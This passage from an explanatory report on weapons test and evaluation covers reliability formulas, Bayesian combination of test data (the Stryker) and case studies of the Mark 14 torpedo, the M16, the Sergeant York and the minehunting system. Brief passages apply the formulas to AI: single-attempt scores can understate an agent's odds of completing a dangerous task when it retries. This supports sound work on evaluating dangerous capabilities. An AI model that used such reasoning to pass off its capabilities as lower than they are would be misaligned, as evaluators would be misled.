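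Maranzano and Spall's method combines data from full-system and subsystem tests. The planner assumes a maximum plausible model error, then finds the mix of tests that keeps total error low at an acceptable cost. When they applied the method to an aircraft-missile system, more full-system tests improved confidence in the whole-system estimate, while more tests of one subsystem improved it only slightly.

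### When one success is enough

Some systems succeed if any one of several attempts succeeds. If each of *k* independent attempts has a chance *p* of success, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose the Lapwing has a 95 percent chance of shooting down each drone, independently of the others. If an enemy sends fifty drones, and one getting through is enough to destroy the fuel depot, the chance that the depot is destroyed is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.92.

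The same raid is a series system for the defenders, because they have to stop every drone. Their chance of doing so is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. A test report that gives only the per-drone rates, with 95 percent stopped and 5 percent getting through, therefore overstates how dependable the defense will be in a large raid and understates what the attacker can do.

An argument that an AI agent can't do a dangerous task can be wrong if it rests on a low score for single attempts. If the model succeeds once in twenty attempts, a scaffold that allows fifty independent attempts raises its chance of succeeding at least once to 92 percent. This assumes that a failed attempt doesn't prevent the next one, for example by setting off an alarm. If the agent has to build on the success, it also needs a way to know which attempt worked.

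Real systems often mix the two arrangements. Maranzano and Spall's other practical example is a nuclear reactor's emergency cooling system, in which some components must all work and others back each other up. An agent might have a 90 percent chance of completing each step of a ten-step task. With one attempt per step, it would finish the task 35 percent of the time. If it can recognize a failed step and has up to three independent attempts at each, it would finish 99 percent of the time. Using the 90 percent score for a single step to forecast success on the whole task would greatly overestimate the agent without retries and underestimate it with them.

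### When failures share a cause

Both formulas assume that outcomes are independent, which may be false when they share a cause. A faulty generator can stop the Lapwing's radar, screen and launcher together, and fog can help every drone in a raid.

When failures tend to happen together, the series formula underestimates reliability. In the extreme case, a single power fault causes all the failures of the Lapwing's twenty parts. Each part still fails on 1 percent of missions, but they all fail on the same 1 percent, so the truck's reliability is 0.99, not the 0.82 that the formula gives.

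The any-success formula errs the other way, giving an estimate that is too high. Suppose fog covers the depot on half of all nights. Each drone has a 10 percent chance of getting through in fog and none on a clear night, so its average chance is still 5 percent. A raid of fifty almost always succeeds in fog and never succeeds on a clear night, so its overall chance of success is about 50 percent, not the 92 percent the formula gives. The estimate is too high because many of the attempts are wasted on nights when none can work.

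That error is cautious in an inability argument but dangerous for a safety backup, where engineers use the same formula to calculate the chance that at least one backup works. If two radios each fail once in 100 missions and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 missions. But if a shared battery causes one in ten of each radio's failures, both fail together about once in 900.

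The any-success formula can also give too low a probability when attempts depend on each other. Suppose a lock has twenty possible codes. Someone who guesses at random twenty times, forgetting each guess, has a 64 percent chance of opening it, while someone who never repeats a failed guess is certain to open it. In both cases, the first guess has a 5 percent chance of being right. An agent with a memory may therefore succeed more often than it would if its attempts were independent. Similarly, if parts compete for limited power, one may work only by depriving another of it, and the series formula will then give too high a probability.

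Even if engineers don't know how the component results depend on each other, probability theory limits the possible results for the whole system. The reliability of the twenty-part truck must lie between 0.80, if no two parts ever fail on the same mission, and 0.99, if they always fail together. The chance of at least one success in fifty attempts, each with a 5 percent chance of success, can be anything from 5 to 100 percent. Test results for highly reliable parts can therefore give a useful lower bound on dependability, at least if the interfaces are perfect. Results for single attempts hardly limit the estimate of capability unless the testers know how the attempts are related.

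These limits assume that the component results include the shared cause. Component tests often leave it out because engineers run them indoors. Suppose each of the Lapwing's parts is 99 percent reliable in mild weather but only 90 percent reliable on the hottest tenth of days. The truck's true reliability, ignoring interfaces, is about 0.75. Multiplying the mild-weather results gives 0.82, which is too high. Multiplying the parts' year-round averages, 0.981 each, gives 0.68, which is too low. Hot weather can therefore make the estimate too high or too low, depending on whether the component tests included it.

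### How many trials without a failure

Testing the whole system avoids these assumptions, but high reliability takes many trials to demonstrate. A system with reliability *R* has a chance *R*ⁿ of passing *n* independent trials in a row. To show with confidence *C* that its reliability is at least *R*, testers need enough trials that a system no better than *R* would pass them all with a chance of at most 1 − *C*. This gives

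*n* = ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*)

To demonstrate 99 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence, testers need 299 trials without a failure, or 473 trials if they allow one failure. To demonstrate 99.9 percent reliability at the same confidence, they need 2,995 trials without a failure.

The rule can also reject good systems. A weapon with a true reliability of 99.9 percent fails only a tenth as often as the 99 percent requirement permits, but it still has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. A single failure in such a test is therefore weak evidence that the weapon is bad.

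A similar rule applies to distance or time. If a system completes a test without failing, the average distance between failures demonstrated with 95 percent confidence is about a third of the distance covered. In the Army's 2003 operational test of the Stryker, a family of wheeled armored vehicles, the medical evacuation version covered 1,967 miles without a system abort, a failure that takes the vehicle out of service. Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues, in *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, calculate that this demonstrates an average of at least 657 miles between aborts at that confidence level. The requirement was 1,000 miles, so the vehicle would have needed to cover almost 3,000 miles without an abort to demonstrate that it met the requirement.

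Component tests can reduce the number of field trials, but only as far as the model holds. If each of the Lapwing's twenty parts passes 299 trials, 5,980 in all, the product of their reliabilities is at least 0.99 with 95 percent confidence, assuming independence. Passing 299 whole-system trials would establish the same bound, but the component result leaves out the interfaces. With nineteen interfaces at 0.995 each, the truck's true reliability could be as low as 0.90. The same arithmetic applies to an AI that never succeeds at a dangerous task in testing, with successes counted in place of failures.

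### Adding evidence from earlier tests

Few programs can afford 299 field trials, so statisticians try to supplement a short operational test with other data. The most direct way is to pool the results, treating developmental and operational trials as one long test. The National Academies' *Examples of Combining Information* warns that this is justified only if a trial's result doesn't depend on which kind of test it came from. Statisticians can check whether the two sets of results look alike, but even moderate differences are hard to detect with small samples.

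Bayesian methods allow a weaker link between component results and the whole system. The analyst begins with a prior distribution, which gives the plausibility of each possible failure rate before the test, and then uses the test results to update it to a posterior distribution.

In the National Academies' example, a weapon has 20 operational trials, and experts expect it to fail about 5 percent of the time. The analysts express that opinion as a prior distribution that has the same weight as 40 earlier trials with two failures. If the weapon then has no failures in its 20 trials, the upper 95 percent limit on its failure rate is about 8 percent, compared with 14 percent from the trials alone. If it instead fails ten times, the estimated failure rate is 50 percent from the trials alone but only 20 percent when combined with the prior, because the experts' opinion has twice as much weight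 as the trials. The National Academies uses this second case to show the danger of a poorly founded prior.

*A Bayesian Approach to Army Reliability Evaluations* (Griffiths and Thompson, 2014) reports that the Army's independent evaluator does not trust expert opinion in the acquisition process and traditionally relied on methods without priors. This distrust is reasonable, since a prior based on the opinion of the developer's experts could bring their optimism into a test meant to be independent of them.

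A hierarchical Bayesian model takes its prior from data on related equipment. It assumes that the items differ but come from a common population, estimates how much that population varies, and moves each item's estimate toward the average. Estimates based on little data move the most.

The National Research Council's *Assessing Operational Suitability* (1998) shows the effect by applying a closely related method to air-conditioning failures on 13 Boeing 720 aircraft. Observed rates ranged from 3.2 to 16.8 failures per 1,000 hours. If all the aircraft had the same true rate of 10, chance alone could have produced rates from about 5 to 14, so much of the variation was probably noise. The model raised the lowest rate, which was based on only two failures in 623 hours, to about 8.5. It lowered the highest, which was based on 30 failures in 1,788 hours, only to about 13.5. These adjustments make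 sense if the aircraft had essentially the same equipment and operating conditions. If one had a better air conditioner, the model would partly hide the difference.

Similar models can include component data. The analyst draws a diagram showing which parts must all work and which can replace each other, then estimates every part and the whole together. The National Research Council's *Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2015) identifies PREDICT, a method from Los Alamos, as the main work of this kind. Such methods are most valuable when full tests are impossible, and Dickinson and colleagues give the nuclear weapons stockpile as an example. But the diagram is itself a model, and if the analyst leaves out an interface, the posterior distribution will omit it too.

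### The Stryker vehicles

The Stryker is the best published example of what such a combination can achieve. Dickinson and colleagues used the 2003 test results for eight versions of the vehicle. In developmental testing, seven of them covered 192,793 miles with 131 system aborts. In two weeks of operational testing with representative users, all eight covered 66,749 miles with 68 aborts. The simple average distance between aborts fell by a third, from 1,472 miles to 982.

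Several of the versions had too few operational aborts for a useful estimate, so Dickinson and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to data from both tests and all eight versions. They assumed that the versions have different but related reliabilities, and that moving from developmental to operational testing multiplies every version's reliability by the same factor. The standard Pentagon analysis uses an exponential distribution, which keeps the risk of failure constant, but they used a Weibull distribution, which lets the risk rise or fall as a vehicle covers more miles.

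The table compares estimates of miles between system aborts from the standard analysis of the operational test alone and from the combined model. Brackets show 95 percent intervals.

| Version | Operational miles | Aborts | Operational test only | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry carrier | 29,982 | 35 | 857 (616–1,230) | 1,302 (864–1,960) |
| Anti-tank missile | 10,334 | 12 | 861 (493–1,667) | 1,541 (870–2,649) |
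| Commander's | 8,494 | 1 | 8,494 (1,525–335,495) | 2,664 (1,291–5,346) |
| Reconnaissance | 5,374 | 2 | 2,687 (743–22,187) | 2,130 (1,038–4,185) |
| Mortar carrier | 4,521 | 4 | 1,130 (441–4,148) | 1,175 (504–2,412) |
| Engineer squad | 3,771 | 13 | 290 (170–545) | 608 (344–1,043) |
| Fire support | 2,306 | 1 | 2,306 (414–91,082) | 2,114 (994–4,247) |
| Medical evacuation | 1,967 | 0 | At least 657 | 2,529 (751–7,245) |

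The gain is large where the operational test produced few aborts. The commander's vehicle had only one, so the standard analysis gave an absurd upper limit of 335,495 miles. The combined model reduced it to 5,346. Its estimate of 2,664 miles is also much closer than the standard estimate of 8,494 to the developmental result of about 2,200. Dickinson and colleagues note that the Army had made no major changes between the tests that could explain a real improvement to 8,494. The model could even estimate the reliability of the medical evacuation vehicle, which had no developmental data and no aborts, by using data from the other seven versions.

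For the three versions with the most aborts, however, the intervals became wider and the estimates rose sharply. The infantry carrier's estimate rose from 857 miles to 1,302, crossing the 1,000-mile requirement. The extra data don't account for most of that rise, since combining the same counts under an exponential distribution, with one factor for the change of test, gives about 930 miles. Dickinson and colleagues' Weibull model without priors gives 1,149. Whether the infantry carrier, the Army's basic Stryker, met the requirement therefore depended on which distribution the analyst chose. The Weibull fits the data better but extrapolates further, predicting long trouble-free runs from a test in which 52 of 120 records ended before the vehicle had an abort. Dickinson and colleagues accept that the exponential may still be reasonable for estimating averages.

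The size of the drop between the two tests is also uncertain. The hierarchical model puts operational reliability at 0.83 times developmental reliability, but the interval runs from 0.53 to 1.26, so reliability could have improved. The Weibull model without priors gives a factor of about 0.77.

One factor may not suit every version either. In the raw figures, the infantry, anti-tank and engineer vehicles did much worse in the operational test than in the developmental test, while the other four versions with data from both did better. Those four had only eight operational aborts between them, so the difference could easily be chance. It could also mean that soldiers' use was harder on some vehicles than on others, as it was on the turret whose share of failures rose sharply in operational testing. The data are too sparse to decide between these explanations, and the model assumes that the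 same factor applies to every version.

Krometis, Provost and colleagues (2025) returned to the Stryker data in *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation*. They compared several Bayesian methods and measured how much each assumption influenced the result. They found the approach promising but concluded that defensible results need careful, justifiable assumptions.

### Why combining the data remains difficult

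The National Research Council's *Operational Test and Evaluation* (2015) encourages such work but says it poses "difficult research problems" that analysts have explored in only a few cases. Developmental and operational tests can differ in their scoring rules, software versions and interfaces, as well as in their operators and conditions of use. A model has to account for every difference that affects reliability, but a short operational test may produce only a handful of failures from which to estimate those effects.

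The weapon also changes, because engineers repair the faults that a developmental test reveals. The old data then describe a design that no longer exists. Analysts can discount the repaired faults, but a repair may fail or cause a new fault elsewhere. The National Academies describes a method that assigns each known fault a probability of surviving into the operational test. In one of its examples, developmental testing reveals ten kinds of failure. The operational test then produces four of them, at a higher rate, and an eleventh that nobody had seen. Analysts could not have estimated the eleventh's rate from data on the first ten, however much they had.

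Analysts have tried to model the drop in reliability between developmental and operational tests. The National Research Council cites a Bayesian method by Steffey and colleagues (2000) as one of the few attempts it knew of. It objects that the method updates only a single parameter, which limits its use unless someone extends it. With a single number for the whole vehicle, for instance, analysts couldn't tell that the turret had become the main problem. Wayne and Modarres (2014), in *Assessing reliability using developmental and operational test data*, also represent the drop with a scale parameter, in a model for systems that operate continuously.

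How easily testers can reuse earlier results depends on what they want to know. The National Academies points out that if a Stryker fits into a C-130 transport aircraft during a training exercise, that is also valid evidence for an operational evaluation, since the setting makes little difference. Results for effectiveness and survivability are much harder to reuse because they usually depend on the situation.

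Predictions from earlier tests can also be too pessimistic. The Army stopped an operational test of its medium tactical trucks in 1993 because they were unreliable. Engineers then improved them, and analysts used models of reliability growth to predict how each version would do in a later test. In 1995 every version did significantly better than predicted. The National Research Council's 1998 study cited even this favorable error as a reason to doubt the models, and recommended that analysts check such predictions against later test and field results.

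Despite these problems, the operational test office's guidance, DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods*, says it is becoming more common to combine reliability data with Bayesian methods. The National Research Council's 2015 study recommends that evaluators tell decision makers which figures a test demonstrated directly and which they inferred from a model, and show how much the inferred figures change with the assumptions. For the Stryker infantry carrier, that would mean reporting the 857 miles from the operational test alongside the combined model's 1,302.

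## Weapons whose parts passed and whose assembled systems failed

Combining old test results with new ones helps only if the old tests measured something close to the weapon that troops will use. Four American programs had encouraging results from tests that did not meet this condition: the Mark 14 torpedo, the M16 rifle, the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun and the Navy's Remote Minehunting System. Each went wrong for a different main reason.

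### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the US Navy's main submarine torpedo in the Second World War. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance tested it extensively at Newport, Rhode Island, and sent each torpedo to the fleet with a log of its own test runs. In combat, the Mark 14 ran about 10 feet deeper than set, so torpedoes passed under their targets.

The test head caused part of the trouble. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official wartime history, explains that Newport tested torpedoes with a liquid-filled head in place of the warhead. The torpedo expelled the liquid at the end of its run and floated, so the Navy could reuse it. These heads had once weighed about as much as the warheads, but the Bureau then enlarged the explosive charge in stages, from 507 pounds of TNT to 668 pounds of Torpex. The heavier nose made live torpedoes run deeper than the ones Newport had tested.

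But the light heads explain only some of the 10-foot error. According to the Naval Submarine League, Newport's tests in October 1941 indicated that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, and the Bureau blamed the heads. If the Bureau was right, the heads account for less than half of the error.

The rest came from the depth gear, which controlled the torpedo's depth by sensing water pressure. The designers had moved the sensor to the tapering tail, where water rushing past a fast torpedo lowers the pressure on its skin. The gear responded as if the torpedo were too shallow and steered it down. Newport checked the depth with a recorder in the test head, but the recorder also measured pressure, and the flow lowered the pressure there by almost the same amount. Both instruments therefore gave nearly the same wrong depth. The recorder passed calibration in still water because the error appeared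 only when the torpedo was moving. The error was nearly twice as large at 46 knots as at 33.

Earlier tests and exercises had shown signs of the depth error. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, which show depth directly, but when the nets disagreed with the recorder, the testers trusted the recorder because nets rarely hang straight in a current. In a 1938 exercise off California, half of one destroyer command's torpedoes malfunctioned, and many surfaced with mud on their heads in water 90 feet deep. The Bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance. Ordinary exercises could not reveal the error because crews set practice torpedoes to run under the target ship, to avoid damaging the ship or the torpedo, and nobody measured how far under they went.

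In June 1942, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in the southwest Pacific, had a submarine fire three torpedoes through a fishing net at Albany, Western Australia, to measure how deep they ran. Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss* reports that the torpedoes were unarmed but weighted like live ones, and that the first two, set for 10 feet, tore the net at 25 and 18 feet. The Bureau of Ordnance rejected the result, the Naval Historical Society of Australia reports, but five more shots in July also ran deep, and on August 1 the Bureau told the fleet about the 10-foot error. Cox (2017), the head of the Navy's history office, estimates in *H-008-3* that Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes before the net tests.

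Correcting the depth exposed faults in both of the torpedo's firing mechanisms. One was a magnetic device meant to set off the warhead beneath a ship, where the hull had no armor. In 1926 the first torpedo to carry it in a live test sank an old submarine, and the Navy never repeated a destructive test before the war. The device relied on the way a ship disturbs the earth's magnetic field, which changes with latitude, but later trials took place mostly at one magnetic latitude. In the Pacific it sometimes fired too early. Submarine crews estimated that about 10 percent of shots exploded early, while the Bureau estimated no more than 2 percent from combat reports. Neither figure is firm, because an early explosion can look like a hit through a periscope. The Pacific Fleet ordered its submarines to disable the device in 1943, on July 24 according to the Bureau's history and on June 24 according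 to Cox.

The submarines then depended on the contact mechanism, which should have fired when the torpedo struck a hull. It had worked well in an aircraft torpedo that ran at 33.5 knots. At the Mark 14's 46.3 knots, the forces of a square hit were nearly twice as great and bent the pins that guided the firing pin. The torpedo was therefore more likely to explode on a glancing hit than on a square one. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a Japanese tanker and claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvos exploded. The Bureau then fired torpedoes at armor plate, the submariners at Pearl Harbor fired them at a cliff, and both found the fault.

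Combat records were also unreliable. *Torpedoes* notes that a mid-1943 report from the Pearl Harbor submarine command listed only nine failures of the contact mechanism in more than 1,800 torpedoes fired.

One realistic test would not have been enough, because each fault hid the next. A shot that passes 10 feet under a ship does not test the torpedo's contact mechanism. The Navy would have had to fire full-weight, live torpedoes at real targets, fix what failed and fire again, at about $10,000 a shot. Cox says the Navy never tested production torpedoes against an actual target before the war. In 1943 the chief of the Bureau ordered that no torpedo device become standard until it had been tested in conditions as close as possible to battle.

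### The M16 rifle

In May 1967 the House Armed Services Committee appointed a subcommittee under Representative Richard Ichord to investigate the M16, the rifle American troops were using in Vietnam. Its *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program* (1967) found that soldiers and Marines had experienced serious and excessive malfunctions, and blamed them mostly on a change of gunpowder. The U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968) answered the findings one by one and accepted many of them.

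Until May 1964 the Army had approved only one powder for the M16's cartridges, an extruded powder from Du Pont. Time's *Defense* reports that Du Pont could not mass-produce it to specification, so Olin Mathieson came to supply most of the ammunition with a different type, ball powder. The new powder could give the bullet its required speed, but the M16 uses gas from the fired cartridge to work its action, and with ball powder its rate of automatic fire rose from about 850 shots a minute to 1,000.

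The Army's Frankford Arsenal compared the two kinds of cartridge and reported the results in February 1966. The ball-powder cartridges produced less pressure in the chamber, which is desirable, but more pressure at the port where the rifle draws off gas. Rifles using them also fired faster, fouled more and malfunctioned more often. Testing the ammunition alone could therefore miss the problem. The House inquiry concluded that test data had not supported the change of powder. The Army panel objected to the wording of that finding but agreed that no record of adequate testing existed.

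The Army's acceptance test could already detect the faster firing, because every rifle's rate of fire had to fall within a set range. Colt's, the manufacturer, warned that more than half of its rifles would fail if it had to test them with both ball and extruded powder, and the Army let it use extruded powder alone. Up to September 1966, troops in Vietnam used about 99 million rounds, 89 million of which contained ball powder, so Colt's was testing with a powder found in about a tenth of the ammunition in the field. The Army panel found nothing to refute this account, and added that the project manager had thought poor quality control of the rifles caused the fast firing.

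The two investigations disagreed about how much harm the powder did. The House inquiry called it the major contributor to malfunctions. The Army panel agreed only if every malfunction counted equally, because the fast firing the powder caused led mainly to failures to feed the next cartridge, which were less serious. The most serious malfunction was a spent cartridge stuck in the chamber, which the panel attributed to poor cleaning, worn extractor parts, and corroded, pitted chambers. The Army was partly responsible for the poor cleaning. It had known since June 1963 that soldiers would need a chamber brush, but it didn't award a contract for one until May 1966, and some riflemen in Vietnam still had none in February 1968. Training was also poor, and some men were oiling their ammunition.

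The inquiry also called the original rifle excellent and reliable, which would mean that the new powder made it unreliable. The Army panel disagreed, reporting malfunction rates of up to 14 per 1,000 rounds before 1962, 3.0 in the evaluation of 1962 and 1963, and 3.4 in 1968. If those tests were comparable, the rifle was unreliable at first, improved greatly before the powder changed, and was about as reliable in 1968 as it had been five years earlier. By 1968, though, the Army had fitted a new buffer to slow the action and plated the chamber with chrome, before it had tests to justify either change. Independent testing later confirmed that the changes reduced malfunctions, although in Panama the combination of ball powder and the chrome chamber led to more failures to fire.

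An endurance test with ammunition from Army depots would have exposed the powder problem. A test that also exposed the cleaning problem would have required ordinary soldiers to maintain the rifles in a wet climate, with only the training and equipment the Army was giving them.

### The Sergeant York gun

The Army wanted the Sergeant York to travel with its tanks and protect them from low-flying aircraft and helicopters. To save time and money, it chose a design built largely from equipment that already worked. Ford Aerospace put two 40-millimeter guns of a proven Swedish design on an M48 tank chassis and aimed them with a radar derived from the one in the F-16 fighter.

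Each part of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had a good record in a different job. Its radar was based on a fighter's, which looks for other aircraft from the air. On the ground, it had to pick out helicopters hovering just above the trees, and it had trouble separating them from their surroundings. The old chassis, now carrying a heavy turret, struggled to keep pace with the Army's newer tanks. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger cancelled the program in August 1985, after operational tests that year. It had cost about $1.8 billion, and he judged that the gun did not improve enough on existing weapons to justify its price.

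Before choosing the Ford design in 1981, the Army looked beyond the parts' records and had prototypes from two companies compete by shooting at drone aircraft. Drones in open sky are much easier targets for a radar than a helicopter behind a tree line. A trial of the complete vehicle, driving with a tank unit and fighting low-hovering helicopters, would have shown the weaknesses before the Army ordered production vehicles.

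The Sergeant York might have been cancelled even if its parts had worked well together. By the mid-1980s Soviet helicopters could carry missiles with a longer range than its shells, so even a perfectly working gun would have left the tanks exposed to some attacks.

### The Remote Minehunting System

The Remote Minehunting System was an uncrewed diesel craft that traveled mostly under water and towed a sonar. Sailors on a Littoral Combat Ship, a small warship, would launch it to search for mines while the ship stayed at a distance. The Navy started the program in 1993 and required the vehicle to run an average of 75 hours between failures serious enough to end a mission.

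The system did so badly in 2007 that the Navy abandoned its initial operational test. In 2010, costs had risen so far that the law required a review, after which the Navy began a program to make the vehicle more reliable. From then on, the Navy and the operational test office, DOT&E, disagreed about whether the vehicle was improving.

| Version of the vehicle | Navy's estimate (hours between mission failures) | DOT&E's estimate |
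|---|---|---|
| In use by 2010 | 44.4 | 21.8 |
| Tested in late 2013 | 192.5 | 31.3 |
| Upgraded for the ship, August 2015 | 39 | 25.0 |
| Upgraded for the ship, all data to the end of August 2015 | – | 22.7 |

The Navy's and DOT&E's reliability estimates differed most for late 2013, though both came from the same tests. DOT&E found that the Navy had counted as operating time the hours sailors spent analyzing sonar data after a mission, when the vehicle was out of the water and switched off. The Navy had also left out several failures that would have stopped a real mission. Doubling the hours and ignoring two thirds of the failures, for example, would raise the estimate sixfold, which is about how far apart the two estimates were.

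The contractor's tests earlier that year had similar weaknesses. They ran for 438 hours, from shore and in calm conditions, so the vehicle was never exposed to the rough handling of a launch or recovery at sea. The scoring rules also permitted extra maintenance if the crew finished it within two hours. DOT&E judged that the rules inflated the reliability estimate at least twofold. The Navy nevertheless told Congress in 2013 that tests had shown reliability "substantially exceeding requirements". DOT&E's *FY 2016 Annual Report* (2016) contrasts that statement with its own figure of 31.3 hours.

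The version in those tests could not have operated from the ship because it lacked the necessary structural changes and radios. This was one of the reasons DOT&E refused to approve an operational assessment of it in 2014. The Navy upgraded the vehicle and tested four aboard USS *Independence* from April to August 2015. This developmental test was meant to show that the system was ready for operational testing. The vehicles failed 15 times in 265.7 hours, or once every 17.7 hours. The crew launched them 24 times but recovered them only 18 times, and a support craft had to tow one back to port six times. The ship averaged five hours of minehunting a week, less than a tenth of the pace in the Navy's mission profile.

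USNI News' *McCain, Reed Chide Navy Over Problems with LCS Mine Countermeasure Package* (2015) reported that the Navy's preliminary figure for the vehicle's reliability in the 2015 tests was 39 hours, much lower than the Navy's earlier claims. That was about half the requirement, and less than the Navy had estimated in 2010, before the reliability program. Navy officials accepted that the vehicle broke down too often but argued that it could still do its job. DOT&E rejected the argument because the ship had managed so little minehunting.

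By DOT&E's scoring, the upgraded vehicle failed about as often in shore tests as it did aboard ship. In shore tests in early 2015, it failed seven times in 163.4 hours, or once every 23.3 hours. In the two periods of shipboard testing combined, it failed 18 times in 404.7 hours, or once every 22.5 hours. Most of the apparent collapse in reliability came from the way the Navy had scored the earlier results.

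Operating from the ship added problems that hours between failures don't describe well. The vehicle rolled violently in the ship's wake, which damaged the recovery equipment. Radio links dropped out. The crew couldn't make many of the repairs without help from shore. In the 2014 tests aboard the ship, the sonar correctly found some mines that operators then failed to pass on to the separate system that destroys them. The written requirements covered little of this. The required search rate, for instance, set no limit on false alarms and excluded the time spent recovering from failures, so the system could have met every key requirement and still been unable to clear mines at the pace the ship needed.

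In August 2015 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee, John McCain and Jack Reed, wrote to the Navy about the program. The Navy was planning to order two more vehicles at about $31 million each, according to Defense News' *Official* (2015). Instead, the Navy commissioned an independent review, and it cancelled the program in early 2016. DOT&E reports that the Navy then concluded that shore-based measurements had made the vehicle seem more mature than it was. An earlier test in which the ship's own crew carried out a complete mine search from the ship would have revealed the problems with recovery, radios and repairs. The Navy could have learned that the vehicle was unreliable without another test, by counting the hours and failures of 2013 differently.

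### Four reasons for misleading results

The reasons overlap. Each program had one main problem, but most had traces of the others.

| Reason | Mark 14 | M16 | Sergeant York | Remote Minehunting System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative test article | **Light test heads** | Factory tests with the less common powder | – | 2013 version could not operate from the ship |
| Part changed after testing | Heavier charge, higher speed | **New powder** | – | Vehicle altered to fit the ship |
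| Poor integration | Depth sensor in the wrong place | Powder unsuited to the rifle's gas system | **Radar, guns and chassis** | Launch, recovery and radio links |
| Favorable scoring | Net results discounted | Failing powder left out of acceptance tests | – | **Idle time counted, failures left out** |

Only the failures caused by poor integration directly support the idea that good parts can make a bad whole. Newport tested complete torpedoes, and Colt's test-fired complete rifles. Their results misled the services because the tested torpedoes had the wrong head and the tested rifles used the wrong powder. Requiring every weapon to pass a whole-system test would not have helped unless someone also checked that the tested system matched the one used in combat. The current requirements for production-representative trucks and software in a program like the fictional Lapwing's address this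 problem.

Changes made after testing are harder to control because so many of them look harmless. The torpedo's heavier charge was better as a charge, and the rifle's ball powder could meet the requirement for bullet speed. But the charge did harm by changing the torpedo's balance, and the powder by changing the rifle's gas pressure. Nobody would measure these effects when testing the charge or the cartridge for its main purpose. No program can repeat its field tests after every change, so engineers have to decide which changes matter, and to do that they need to know how the part affects everything around it.

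Correcting favorable scoring doesn't require another test. Two organizations produced estimates from the same minehunting data that differed by a factor of six, and more hours of testing under the Navy's rules would not have helped. More runs with the depth recorder at Newport would not have helped either, though the testers there were honestly mistaken and had no other set of rules to compare with their own.

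The cases also differ in how much people knew at the time. The Bureau of Ordnance believed its depth readings, and even in August 1942 it could not explain the 10-foot error. But Colt's told an Army committee in March 1964 that ball powder made the rifle fire too fast, before the new powder was approved that May. In the minehunting program, DOT&E's objections were on record for more than a year before the cancellation. Nobody needed a more realistic test to discover the rifle and minehunting problems, though one might have made them harder to dismiss.

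### Why failures alone give no failure rate

Historians and auditors wrote about these four weapons because they failed. A list of failures leaves out the weapons that tested well and then worked, so it can't show how often good test results lead to a bad weapon. Counts of whole programs, in which between a quarter and four fifths fell short, are the right evidence for that rate, but they don't show how many failures had the causes described here. Other programs may have changed a powder or used a light test head without harm, and nobody would have had a reason to investigate.

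Serious faults can also escape notice when a weapon is seldom fired, so its reputation for failure depends partly on how much people use it. The Mark 10, an older submarine torpedo, entered service in 1915 and ran four feet too deep, but the Bureau didn't warn the fleet until January 1942. Crews had fired very few live Mark 10s by then, so the fault caused little trouble and is now mostly forgotten. The destroyers' torpedo, the Mark 15, shared the Mark 14's magnetic exploder. The Bureau's history calls it rugged and relatively reliable, while Cox writes that it had most of the same problems, which took longer to appear because destroyers had fewer chances to fire it.

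Hindsight makes the right test look obvious. A fishing net was cheap, but to think of using one in 1938, the Navy would have had to guess that depth needed checking and that its own recorder might be wrong. The people who wrote the records also had reputations to defend. The Bureau's history criticizes the Bureau less than Cox does. The Naval Submarine League warns that submariners exaggerated their own part in fixing the torpedo. DOT&E published its harshest summary of the minehunting program in a report that also defended the value of its own work.

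Comparisons between similar weapons are better evidence than single failures. Cox notes that Japan test-fired live torpedoes at real ships before the war and had reliable torpedoes during it. According to the League, German torpedoes had almost the same three faults as American ones, including a magnetic exploder that Germany had not properly tested. Realistic testing may explain the difference, but Japan also avoided magnetic exploders, which gave trouble in every navy that tried them, so its simpler design may have mattered as much.

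A weapon can miss a specification and still work well as a whole. The Virginia-class submarine missed two of its key performance requirements in its initial operational test, but DOT&E judged it operationally effective and suitable because it did at least as well as the older Los Angeles class in every mission.

The competition to build the Army's Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, a partial replacement for the Humvee, allowed a closer comparison because three companies developed vehicles for the same requirement. All three tested extensively and had programs to improve reliability, but only one met the Army's reliability goals. DOT&E concluded from the differences between them that companies should base their early predictions on tests of a representative vehicle in realistic conditions, and should agree with the government in advance on what counts as a failure. Three companies are too few to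 prove this, but one of them succeeded, which allows a comparison that the four failures alone do not.

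## Weapons that did better in the field than their tests predicted

In September 2001 the operational test office reported to Congress that the Predator, a remotely piloted reconnaissance aircraft, was neither operationally effective nor suitable. On October 7 a Predator fired a missile at a target in Afghanistan. In December President George W. Bush told military cadets that the armed forces clearly didn't have enough unmanned vehicles. The details only partly support the impression that the test badly underestimated the Predator.

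### The Predator's operational test

The Predator was a slow, propeller-driven aircraft, 27 feet long, that carried video and infrared cameras and a radar. Its crew flew it from a ground station by radio, or by satellite link when it was far away. The Pentagon had developed it quickly as a technology demonstration, and it had flown over Bosnia, Kosovo and Iraq before its initial operational test.

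DOT&E's *Annual Report FY2001* (2002) describes that test, which the Air Force's operational test agency ran in Nevada in October 2000 with four aircraft, a ground station and 58 people. The agency had already collected reliability data from several months of training flights. Two flights then tested particular missions, and finally the unit spent seven days trying to keep continuous watch over a simulated battlefield. The Air Force required a Predator to be on station 75 percent of the time, not counting bad weather, at up to 400 nautical miles from base.

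The *RQ-1 Predator Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E) Test Support Plan* (Kilmurray, 2000) called for mission flights in which the Predator's crew would verbally guide attack aircraft to targets, watch the bombs land and pass on corrections, then do the same for a mortar team. Between the air strikes and the mortar fire, the crew was to look for a simulated downed airman, who would signal with a radio, a mirror, smoke and colored panels, and would also try hiding. A qualified air controller in the ground station helped with the strikes, and a trained artillery spotter helped with the mortars. The plan left out enemy threats because the Air Force had no established tactics for the Predator in these missions. Expert help and the absence of an enemy are common reasons why a weapon does better in a test than in the field.

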